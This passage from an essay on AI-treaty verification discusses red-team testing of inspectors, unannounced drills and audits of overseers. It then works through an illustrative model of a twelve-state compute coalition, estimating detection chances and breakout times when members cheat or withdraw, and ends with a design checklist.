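Inspectors can practise before a treaty takes effect. In 2014 the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban spent five weeks searching an area near the Dead Sea in Jordan for signs of an imaginary explosion. Baker and colleagues say AI verification still needs pilot programmes and adversarial testing, and suggest that companies and national AI security institutes could take part. A volunteer host usually wants the pilot to succeed, so the organisers should also pay a separate team to hide a harmless computation that breaks the rules.

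Once inspections are routine, the institution can plant violations without telling the inspectors. These tests may reveal embarrassing failures. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The OPCW regularly tests the laboratories it relies on by sending them prepared samples, and those that do badly can lose their approval.

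A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the inspectors' detection rate. If they find 18 of 20 planted violations, their true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. The organisers should deposit a sealed record of each planted violation beforehand, so that a real cheat can't claim to have been part of a test.

A drill can measure how quickly an institution would respond only if participants don't know what is coming. Before a 2003 drill at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. The Energy Department's inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable. An AI council could send its members a realistic alarm on a random date and time each step until they voted. But governments would have to know that no real penalty could follow, which would make it easier to vote against a friend than in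 a real case.

A second team could audit the overseers by re-examining closed cases with the countries' names removed. Suppose the overseers had cleared 90 per cent of their allies' doubtful cases and 60 per cent of everyone else's, while the second team cleared 70 per cent of both. With enough cases, the difference would be good evidence of favouritism. However, the audit would probably miss an overseer who was dishonest only in the most important case.

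### A twelve-member coalition under test

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Twelve states hold 100 units of compute. State A has 30, state B has 20, and ten small states have 5 each. One of the small states, S, makes the coalition's chips. A forbidden training run needs 60 units, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. The other assumptions are:

- **Detection.** The members rely on site inspections, a register of chips and national intelligence. Each detects half of violations, and they succeed or fail together in 10 per cent of cases.
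- **Decision.** An investigation takes 2.5 months and a vote takes one. Action needs eight votes, and each honest member supports it in 80 per cent of real cases. The accused can't vote. If the vote fails, the council investigates and votes again.
- **Other delays.** Members need four months to notice a violation and half a month to cut off the violator's chips.
- **Departures.** Two members would leave after three departures, and the rest after six. Members would treat the loss of S as three departures and the loss of A as six.

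The breakout time below is the time before the forbidden run could start. For states that have left, the chance of detection is the chance of detecting preparations for that run, since everyone can see the withdrawal itself.

| Event | Chance of detection | Months to decide | Months to notice, decide and act | Breakout time (months) | Others who leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One small member cheats | 84% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 16.6 | None |
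| One small member leaves | 73% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 16.6 | None |
| Two small members leave and pool their chips | 73% | 5.2 | 9.7 | 12.0 | None |
| S leaves | 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 9.4 | Two |
| S and the two that follow it pool their chips | 50% | 8.0 | 12.5 | 5.2 | None |
| A corrupt chief inspector protects a small cheat | 50% | 6.7 | 11.2 | 16.6 | None while it is secret |

If one small member leaves, inspectors lose access to its sites, but the coalition still has ample time to act. If two leave, the coalition would finish responding 2.3 months before they could start the run, though that margin depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the two could start after 9.3 months, before the coalition had finished responding.

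The departure of S is much more serious. S takes the chip register with it and could double its own compute every six months. If only S left, the others would have less than a month to spare, and only if they could still cut off a state that makes its own chips. When two more members leave, the coalition fails by a wide margin. It now needs eight votes from nine members, which it gets on only 44 per cent of ballots. Lowering the requirement to six votes would cut the total response time to 8.3 months, still longer than the 5.2 available. The coalition would do better to keep the two wavering members, perhaps by guaranteeing them chips from a shared reserve or a second supplier.

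The corrupt chief inspector controls both the site inspections and the register, so only national intelligence can expose the cheat. The inspector also wastes the first investigation, which adds a delay of 2.5 months. The coalition can still act in time, but about three times as many violations escape detection. Moving the register to a separate office would raise the chance of detection to 73 per cent.

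These tests miss a larger weakness in the coalition. State A could start the forbidden run after 4.6 months and state B after 7.4, but the coalition needs 8.7 months to respond to either. If A left, everyone else would leave too. The coalition's designers can claim at most a 73 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run in time if up to two small members other than S leave, provided that efficiency grows no faster than sixfold a year.

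Designers of a real coalition would have different numbers but could use the same checklist:

| Question | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Which members can defect without serious harm? | The answer gives a number but doesn't name the largest members or the chip supplier |
| Can the others act before breakout? | The margin disappears if algorithms improve faster than expected |
| Does detection survive the loss of one office? | One person can suppress two kinds of evidence |
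| Can the council still act after some members leave? | The number of votes needed stays fixed as membership falls |
| Who would follow the first state to leave? | Nobody has asked which members depend on it |
| Do the rules suit each major member's politics? | A government can lawfully refuse the inspections that matter most |
| Can inspectors find a planted violation? | They knew the date, or nobody has planted one in the past year |
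| Who checks the overseers? | The overseers choose their own auditors |
| When did someone last repeat these tests? | The results are older than the latest major change in chips or algorithms |
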